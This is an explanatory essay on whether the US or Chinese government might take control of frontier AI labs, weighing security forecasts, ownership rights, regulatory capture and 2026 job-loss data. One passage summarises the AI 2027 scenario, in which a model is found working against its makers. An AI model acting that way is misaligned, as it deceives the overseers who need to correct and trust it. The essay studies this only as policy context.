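# Government Takeover of Frontier AI Labs in an Economic Crisis

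## Frontier AI labs and how the question of a takeover arose

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and most of the leading labs are in the United States. A government takes over a lab when it takes the major decisions about the lab away from its owners, whether by buying the company, giving it binding orders or gaining influence through contracts and reviews. Essays about AI and war drew wide attention to the possibility in 2024. Two years later, a senator and a president were both talking about public shares in AI companies, and people worried about lost jobs as well as foreign spies. Writers on the subject have given far less attention to whether mass unemployment or a financial collapse could lead a government to take control of a lab than to whether a security emergency could.

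### The parts of a lab

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that trained it. The weights are also easy to move. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), Chinese agents copy a model's weights, about three terabytes of data, out of an American data centre in under two hours.

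A stolen or confiscated model won't improve without researchers, though. Perhaps not very many are needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the core team of a future government project at a few hundred people in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). A lab's researchers can still resign if a government buys its shares or seizes its model.

Computing power is the expensive part, and other companies own much of it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it disclosed that it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for cloud capacity, even if it doesn't use it, as Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres, under a contract that either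 side can end on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A separate financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, likens the labs to heavy industry, because they control so much land, grid capacity and generating plant. In Anthropic's case a good part of that control is contractual, although Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported plans for data centres of its own. A government that acquired every share in the company would acquire a great many leases and purchase commitments along with the weights, and it would still need the cooperation of Google, Amazon and Microsoft to run the models at full scale.

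Customers pay part of frontier labs' costs, and investors cover the rest, which is large at some labs. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone.

States care about frontier AI because the same model can serve hackers, soldiers and economic planners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first withheld from the public because of its skill at finding flaws in software. Press reports later said the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The article argues that once a company treats a model as too dangerous for ordinary release, it has conceded the main premise for state control, and the remaining dispute is over who decides. The Pentagon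 and Anthropic had such a dispute earlier that year over the company's limits on military use. Suppliers can also influence these decisions. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around the safeguards of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and the government temporarily restricted access to it.

The Cairo Review observes that the Chinese state has less need to seize AI companies because it already steers them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A clumsy seizure could also drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable.

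### Forecasts that start from national security

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He said he was describing what he expected to happen, not what he wanted. He argued that officials would insist on such a project once they believed what the labs believed about their own technology.

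Aschenbrenner argued that if a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide a war, no government would leave its development to a start-up. He compared the existing arrangement to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. In his view, private companies could not keep Chinese intelligence away from the weights, and a chief executive should not hold what amounted to a military command. He also thought competition would push the labs through the most dangerous period without a pause for safety work. He expected the government to move late and then very fast, as it did in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of officials dismissing the pandemic. The trigger might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

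*Situational Awareness* predicts an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to confiscation. Cloud companies, labs and government would form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily and Congress would fund. The paper also forecasts mass automation, with AI agents beginning to take over software engineering and other office work around 2027. In this forecast, the government steps in because the automation convinces officials of the technology's power, not because of unemployment.

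The idea soon had official backing, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation and gives espionage and sabotage as the reasons for such a project.

On 27 August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke published a different forecast, *Soft Nationalization*. They thought a single national project was unlikely. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had built their long-term plans around their AI models, so nationalization would meet huge legal and political resistance. It might also destroy the private competition that had put the United States ahead. They expected officials to adopt one policy measure after another instead, with full public ownership as a last resort. A commenter on the post objected that a government frightened enough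 of superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that ownership would add little, because a state can control security-related uses of AI while the company stays private.

That reply is persuasive on security but much less so on economics. Control over military uses doesn't give a government a share of the profits. For that, it has to tax the labs or own them. Cheng and Katzke noted that the United States has taken over and bailed out very large companies to keep the economy stable, and that it might use the levers they described for the same purpose. They judged this less relevant. Their three scenarios concern a drain of researchers to China and Saudi Arabia, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and an AI technique that makes bioweapons easy to design.

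*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional lab, OpenBrain. It was meant as a prediction, but warns that its uncertainty increases sharply after 2026. In February 2027, a White House memo sets out the president's options, up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry talk him out of the drastic ones, fearing they would cripple the companies producing the advances. China then steals the model weights, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By August, officials have a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. In the more hopeful of the two endings, the president carries out what *AI 2027* calls soft nationalization, using the act to shut down five trailing projects and sell most of their computing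 power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent.

The scenario also covers job loss. In May 2027, officials wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, but take some comfort from the fact that OpenBrain has not released its best models. In July the company releases a cheap model, the hiring of programmers nearly stops, and the company's net approval stands at minus 35 percent. The government responds with job training and unemployment insurance and points to a booming stock market. In the hopeful ending, Congress adds payments like those made during the pandemic. Job loss does not help change who runs the lab until October, after a whistleblower has leaked evidence that the newest model works against its makers. The White House, worried about the model, the company's power and jobs, puts officials on a joint committee that manages the lab. It also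 considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

So even in a scenario with many lost jobs, the job losses alone lead to relief payments, while the government steps into the company because of theft, China and a deceptive model. Other work also tends to emphasize non-economic reasons for government involvement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to step in as AI gains economic and military importance, but they describe the national project as a race for control over AI worldwide. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour forecasting workshop with a central estimate of 34 percent for a project led by the US government, and a 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61. If such a project came first, participants saw a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies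 would control it. The Cairo Review lists four triggers, none of them economic: a dangerous new capability, a development that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock.

The economic route to a takeover therefore needs its own argument. Guards and security clearances inside a lab directly address the theft of weights. But if millions of people lost their jobs, government possession of the weights would not by itself help them. They would need income or new jobs, which a government can pay for without taking the companies from their owners. Anyone who predicts a takeover on economic grounds has to explain why this support would fail, or why voters would not accept it as enough.

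### The turn to jobs and wealth in 2026

In 2026 politicians and executives began to make parts of such an argument. In April OpenAI published a 13-page plan for a national fund, paid for in part by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) described the plan along with the company's ideas for shifting taxes from payrolls to capital gains. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in them. Lichtenberg attributed the convergence partly to Trump's supporters, who had grown hostile to AI over jobs and the power of a few technologists. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the Sanders plan as a step towards merging state and corporation.

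Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, said he had spent six months telling other executives that the government would nationalize them. He based this prediction on layoffs. Technology companies had cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026 by early June, and several cited spending on AI. Karp complained that some were blaming AI for cuts that had other causes, which he thought fed the demand for nationalization. If he is right, public anger could grow faster than the job losses AI actually causes.

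These proposals all involve sharing gains. A public fund can hold stock and pay dividends without controlling the model weights or directing the research, so the events of 2026 are better evidence that public ownership has become respectable than that an economic takeover is near.

### Two economic routes

AI could bring on an economic crisis by succeeding or by failing, and a government would meet a very different company in each case.

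If AI succeeds, employers use it in place of people. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, modelled how far this might go by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, which would have little political effect. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Labs in such a boom would probably be rich and expensive to buy. The dispute with them would be over who receives the money and how quickly the change comes. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 recommendation from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, job losses are severe but are not the reason for state action. Only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but the decisive step is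 a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence.

If AI companies fail, the first problem will be paying for computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, wrote that Anthropic has committed itself to suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. Its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in its November filing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic can easily leave some contracts, such as the one with SpaceX, but it can't easily get out of the minimum payments it owes the big cloud companies. If it defaulted, those companies would bear the loss, along with whoever lent against the data centres and chips. The damage could spread to the wider economy.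 Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, cites a St. Louis Fed analysis that attributes about 38 percent of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, though some economists dispute the figure. This kind of crisis could happen before AI had put many people out of work, and a lab would then be cheap to take over and would want the government's help.

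Both can happen at once. A model may replace workers and still earn its maker too little if rivals sell something similar for less. Public ownership is then hard to classify. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", because voters would be told they were sharing in the wealth of AI while their money covered the companies' losses.

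### Main events of 2025 and 2026

- **2025:** The Trump administration took an equity stake in the chipmaker Intel, a decision that CEI's *Welcome to the Machine* sets beside OpenAI's later proposals.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's limits on military use of its models.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed an order asking labs to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release.
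- **2 June 2026:** Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
- **Mid-2026:** The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.
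- **10 November 2026:** Anthropic disclosed obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing.

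## The difference between owning, directing and capturing a lab

In June 2026, President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies. That same month, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company withdrew them worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The licence requirement determined who could use the models without giving the government the money, and perhaps votes, that shares would bring. One way to distinguish such measures is to ask which of the owners' rights each transfers to the government.

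### Seven rights over a lab

A lab's shareholders profit through dividends and rising share prices, and they vote, mostly to choose the board. The board appoints the managers, and the managers decide who can access the weights, when to release a model, what uses to allow, and how to divide computing power between research and customers.

Law and contracts can separate rights that usually go together. A golden share, for example, carries vetoes or other powers out of proportion to its price. The British government used golden shares to keep a near veto over mergers and other core decisions at companies it had privatized, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Take Equity Stakes for Public Purposes*. In 2025 Trump obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share gives the president extensive control over U.S. Steel's operations, according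 to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*.

Having a copy of the weights can also matter more than owning the company. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of a model no longer depends on the vendor's usage policy, staff or finances. In a financial collapse, the vendor's finances would be the main worry, since the lab might close.

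The table compares what a government usually gains from each of six instruments. Reporting duties require a lab to tell officials about its models, tests and computing clusters. Procurement terms are the conditions in government contracts. Binding orders direct a company that remains privately owned, and the entries for them assume that a law authorizes the order. In a conservatorship, a government agency runs a company while others still hold the shares, as has happened at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

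| Right | Reporting duties | Procurement terms | Binding orders | Minority stake | Conservatorship | Full nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | No | No | A share | Depends on the terms | Yes |
| Votes | No | No | No | A share, unless waived | Yes | Yes |
| Appointment of managers | No | No | Rarely | A board seat, if agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Access to weights | No | If the contract includes a copy | If the order requires it | No | Yes | Yes |
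| Approval of releases | No | Government versions only | Yes | Only with a veto | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of uses | No | Government uses only | Yes | Only with a veto | Yes | Yes |
| Allocation of computing power | No | Capacity under contract | Yes | Only with a veto | Yes, within supply contracts | Yes, within supply contracts |

A government can order a lab to release only certain models, and only for certain purposes, without taking any shares in it. *Soft Nationalization* lists ways the government could also collect money without owning shares, including a windfall tax on AI profits and compulsory profit-sharing.

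An economic crisis could make officials want several of these rights at once. They might want income to support people who had lost their jobs, and a say in how the lab's AI is used, to slow the replacement of workers in some trades. At an insolvent lab, they might also want new managers. Full nationalization would provide all three, but so might a combination of a tax, an order restricting uses and a conservatorship, which would leave the shares with their existing owners.

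### Control that grows lever by lever

Cheng and Katzke expect governments to use such combinations. They describe thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring tools to permanent government liaisons inside a lab, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Controls on computing power start with compulsory reports and extend through usage caps and permits to public ownership of the main clusters. Rules for staff range from security clearances to, at the extreme, conscription. A government might buy 10 to 25 percent of a lab's shares, demand a golden share, take a majority stake, or buy the lab outright.

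They argue that American labs lead in a technology that will affect the balance of military power. Washington wants to keep its superiority, so it will want more control as the technology improves, and using a package of levers is cheaper than buying a lab. In their scenario of a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons, the government puts its representatives on lab boards, requires clearances and permits for advanced chips, and makes labs devote substantial resources to military work, but it doesn't buy a lab. The only complete buyout in their three scenarios is of a biotech start-up. Replying to a reader, they guessed that government involvement would grow over two to five years, and that whether it reached nationalization would probably depend on how well the early levers worked.

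Several events since 2024 fit this forecast. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, which Grogan interprets as a refusal to leave decisions about military AI to private companies. The licence rule for Anthropic's models followed in June.

The forecast is hard to refute because its list of levers covers almost anything a government could do to a lab, including a full buyout. Its claims about pace and order are easier to test. They would be wrong if the US government nationalized a lab within a few months of treating it as an ordinary company, which Cheng and Katzke call possible but unlikely. They would also be wrong if models became much more powerful over several years while the government's binding powers over labs stayed the same or shrank.

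There was some evidence of this kind of stagnation in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The commitment is voluntary and calls for independent audits and internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". This fits poorly with steady escalation, although a few months are weak evidence about a forecast that covers years.

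A financial collapse would be a harder test of Cheng and Katzke's explanation of why governments take control. If the Treasury bought most of an insolvent lab to protect the lab's creditors, the government would own the company before it had imposed licences, liaisons or clearances, and concern about China would have had little to do with the purchase. Share purchases are on Cheng and Katzke's list, but their explanation would fail in this case.

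### From visibility to seizure

The Cairo Review makes a similar forecast but divides it into stages, which makes the predicted order easier to test. In the first stage, visibility, officials learn what labs are building through compulsory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, they gain a say over risky releases and restrict who may use certain models. In the third, operational integration, labs develop models in classified programmes and come to rely on defence and intelligence contracts, while the government directs some of their computing capacity. The government seriously considers seizure only if these arrangements disappoint it, or after a crisis.

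The essay expects that the United States will not seize the labs unless a sudden jump in capability changes the politics. Labs would stay private but operate like defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in an emergency. It mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats this as early contingency planning.

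Events have not closely followed the order of the stages. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results, a step towards compulsory visibility. Trump's June 2026 order rejected licensing and made early government access voluntary, although AI executives reportedly believe officials expect it anyway. By then Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China, according to The Cairo Review. Operational integration had begun while much of the visibility stage still depended on voluntary cooperation. It makes more sense to treat the stages as kinds of control that can develop at the same time.

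It would count heavily against the essay if a government seized a lab that had already granted it everything in the earlier stages, with no crisis to explain the decision, or if the armed forces relied on frontier models for many years while officials still had no binding say over releases. But the exception for crises would cover almost any takeover during an economic collapse, so the stages give little guidance about how such a takeover would begin.

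### Regulatory capture and political capture

Control over a lab can serve the wrong people whatever legal form it takes. Economists have mostly studied how industries use the state for their own benefit. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may seek subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that weaken substitutes for its product, or help in fixing prices. The idea is now associated with Stigler under the name "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article that he never used the phrase there.

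In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with the railways because rail freight travelled long distances. He took this as a sign that the limits followed the economic interests of the groups involved.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more than this. They define regulatory capture as a result or process in which regulation, on paper or in practice, "is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and into the service of the industry it regulates, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, a critic must:

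- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They object to inferring intent from benefits alone, because an industry can gain by coincidence or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railways' view. A prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the outcome doesn't establish what the commission later did, though scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture.

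Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Evidence of some industry influence therefore isn't enough to justify scrapping oversight of AI labs.

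The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works poorly where companies have made voluntary promises and Congress has not legislated. If Congress passed a licensing law for large training runs, an investigator could compare the law's purpose with how officials applied it. Suppose established labs lobbied for costly tests that did little for safety, the agency adopted them, and start-ups then could not get licences. The investigator might be able to prove capture by combining drafts, meeting records and the agency's own risk assessments.

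Stigler also mentions the reverse possibility, in which an industry "is singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes", but his article says little more about it. The phrase is too broad here, since a purpose that is alien to a lab's owners may be good for the public. Political capture is the narrower case in which people in office use control over a lab to serve themselves instead of the public purpose for which they received that control.

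A test for political capture can follow the same pattern as Carpenter and Moss's test. An investigator would start from the purpose written into the law, order or contract, then show that officials deliberately departed from it to protect their hold on power. Instructions to make a model describe an opposition candidate unfavourably would be strong evidence. It would also be strong evidence if officials quickly approved a loyal company's model but delayed a critic's model with similar test results.

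Harm to a lab does not by itself show political capture. When the government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it applied laws meant to protect procurement to a company that had refused to allow some military uses of its models. Anthropic went to court over this in March 2026. Even if officials had stretched those laws, a charge of political capture would also require proof that they did so for their own political benefit, and not because they thought the military needed the models.

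### Cases near the boundary

OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake would not be a takeover if the shares carried no votes, because it would transfer only income and the company would still make every decision. Moon (2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted all the leading AI companies to hand over such stakes. Some supporters of public ownership want the votes more than the income. The Nation (2026) estimates that dividends from a much larger public holding would probably bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year, and argues that votes and board seats are the better reason to own shares.

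Existing stakes show that the government can own shares in a company without controlling it. It now holds shares in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control. But at Intel, the government promised to vote as management directs, according to the LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*. A passive stake can still affect regulation, because a strict rule on model releases might reduce the value of the government's shares. That gives officials a motive to be lenient, but showing regulatory capture would require evidence that the company worked to get lenient treatment and succeeded.

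A government-friendly executive on a lab's board is harder to classify. If the government has a legal right to fill the seat, it has gained some power to appoint directors. If the company picks a former official to please Washington, the government has gained no legal right, although the new director may pass on what officials want. OpenAI added a former director of the National Security Agency to its board, and a reader of *Soft Nationalization* wondered whether government pressure had influenced the board's make-up. The appointment alone doesn't show whether it had. Better evidence would be a threat before the appointment, or a pattern of votes that followed officials' wishes against the company's interests. Whether such votes amounted to political capture would depend on whose interests those wishes served.

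Informal requests are even harder to trace. Another reader of the same post asked whether private, unannounced pressure could give the government as much control as nationalization. In principle it could. If a lab delays a model only because an official calls, the official has made the decision, even though the company keeps all the rights in the table. In practice, the strength of this pressure depends on what happens to labs that refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business, so other labs have reason to treat a polite request as something stronger. They may also have reason to keep quiet about it. Without a written order, courts and journalists have little to examine, so political capture is most likely to go unnoticed when it happens this way.

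Sometimes a company invites the government in for protection. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed its 5 percent offer while trying to ease political pressure over its models' risks and over who should share the industry's profits. A lab with heavy debts has another reason, because a government that owned shares would lose money if the lab failed and so would have a reason to rescue it. Stigler's theory would lead us to expect companies to seek this kind of help. He also warned that politics brings powerful outsiders into an industry's decisions, so a company that wants a guarantor may get a shareholder that also influences how it is run.

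The invitation shows what the company hoped for. Regulatory capture occurs if the company's efforts lead officials to repeatedly weaken rules or arrange an overgenerous rescue. If those officials also use their new influence to obtain political favours from the lab, both kinds of capture are present. Both sides then gain from the arrangement and have little reason to expose it.

Görgen (2026), a critic of the September 2026 commitment, objects that it leaves audits to companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Those terms plainly suit the companies, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard they are grounds for suspecting capture, not proof of it, especially since much of American policy was already voluntary. The case for capture would be much stronger if records showed that officials had planned binding audits and the companies talked them out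 of it.

### How China steers private labs

Chinese officials can influence most of the decisions in the table without owning the labs. Companies have to file and register their models, which gives the state some control over releases, and cybersecurity reviews and data rules add to that control. Officials can also use party channels and administrative guidance, meaning instructions that aren't laws or court orders. The Cairo Review calls the result state steering.

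Much of Beijing's remaining influence over private labs comes through computing power and state partners. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing, support open-source projects and coordinate work on robots. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan covers government purchases of computing services, leasing, model evaluation and a national system for monitoring and dispatching capacity. A private lab that trains its models in a state company's data centre, or sells to state customers, has strong reasons to follow official priorities. These plans show what Beijing intends, but not how often a lab has changed a model or dropped a product because an official asked.

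Beijing risks driving away engineers if it nationalizes its leading labs, which also depend on open research, commercial customers and the freedom to change direction quickly. A nationalized lab with plenty of state computing power could still fall behind if its staff spent their time reporting to officials. Chinese policy supports private business as well as state companies, and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed this.

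Political capture is hard to identify in China because the test depends on a public purpose separate from the interests of those in office, and the party defines the public purpose. Stopping a model from criticizing the leadership may be the regulation's intended purpose.

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- An indispensable lab resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
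- War or an acute international crisis breaks out.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms with other priorities.
- The state loses control over computing, for example because labs move their work to foreign clusters.

The essay lists large-scale social instability as an example of a serious incident, so mass unemployment could conceivably qualify. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access, restrictions on computing power and a stronger party presence inside the company. The United States has fewer such tools ready. The essay warns that Washington may leave labs too much freedom until a crisis forces it to improvise.

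## When job losses from AI would become an economic and political crisis

An economic crisis could push the federal government to improvise control over the labs, but no law defines how many lost jobs would count as a crisis. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, reached 10 percent again in October 2009, and hit 14.8 percent in April 2020. The government did not take over any company for replacing its workers during those episodes. A high unemployment rate is therefore not enough to predict a takeover, which would also depend on how fast jobs disappear, who loses them, whether the government can afford to help, and whom voters blame.

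### Signs of a crisis

The unemployment rate does not count people who have stopped looking for work or settled for worse jobs. Labour's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, reflects lost pay as well as lost jobs. In the US nonfarm business sector, it was about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. But it had been gradually falling since about 2000, so a low level alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

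The speed of job losses may matter more than the total. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If those losses came evenly and each worker needed six months to find another job, about 750,000 more people would be unemployed at any one time, or less than 0.5% of the labour force. If the same losses came within two years and each search took a year, 7.5 million more people would be unemployed, or more than 4% of the labour force.

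The crisis levels in this table are judgements, set near the worst American recessions since the Second World War where a comparison exists.

| Sign | Recent reading | Crisis level |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0 percent, November 2026 | Above 10 percent |
| Labour's share of income | About 54 percent, third quarter of 2025 | Below 49 percent |
| Speed | Unemployment down 0.1 points in a month | Unemployment up three points within a year |
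| Who loses | Mainly young people seeking work in exposed occupations | Mid-career workers in many occupations |
| Public finances | Federal deficit of about $1.8 trillion, fiscal year 2025 | Revenue falling for several years while spending on benefits grows |

Labour's share of income would drop to about 49 percent if total pay fell by a tenth and output stayed the same. If unemployment rose quickly and stayed high, that would be an economic crisis regardless of other indicators. It would become a political crisis for the labs if voters blamed AI and thought the government's relief was inadequate.

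### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI, as Palantir's Alex Karp complained. As of June, Goldman's modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. At that pace, adding six percentage points to the unemployment rate would take more than seventy years.

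The number of job cuts that companies blame on AI also swings too much to reflect the technology's actual effect on jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, a drop of 97 percent, and companies were more often citing market and economic conditions.

Some of these cuts free up money for AI even where AI isn't taking over the work, as Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has argued. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but it hasn't replaced those workers with AI. This matters for policy because such jobs could return if spending on AI fell.

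Press coverage often does not make this distinction. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, Garekar (2026) wrote in June that AI had already eliminated more than 115,000 jobs that year. Readers who take such totals as a measure of displacement will think the crisis is further along than the employment data suggest.

### The labour market in late 2026

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment still dipped to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that this happened because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 that month and a million over the year. One economist he quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work had it.

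With net immigration near zero, the economy doesn't need many new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, made this point in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), noting that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. But when the labour force shrinks, some of the people leaving it could be workers whom AI had discouraged from looking for jobs. The monthly totals don't distinguish them from retirees and departing immigrants.

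Researchers find clearer signs of trouble among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could speed up or take over. Total employment in the sample had grown about 6 percent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown about 4 percent.

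Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, which narrows when they account for the education an occupation requires and is smaller in national surveys.

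Employment declines around earlier recessions are another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared young workers' employment in exposed industries with their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. It found a relative decline of about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same industries showed declines of about 15 and 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed.

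The recent decline came without a recession, however, and is larger than the declines Meng and Chen usually find outside downturns. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but this time their employment held up. AI is therefore still a plausible cause, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. High interest rates could also have made employers reluctant to hire beginners.

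The unemployment figures are even less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't searching. However, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs faster. The measures may disagree partly because they count different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, even though there is one fewer young programmer.

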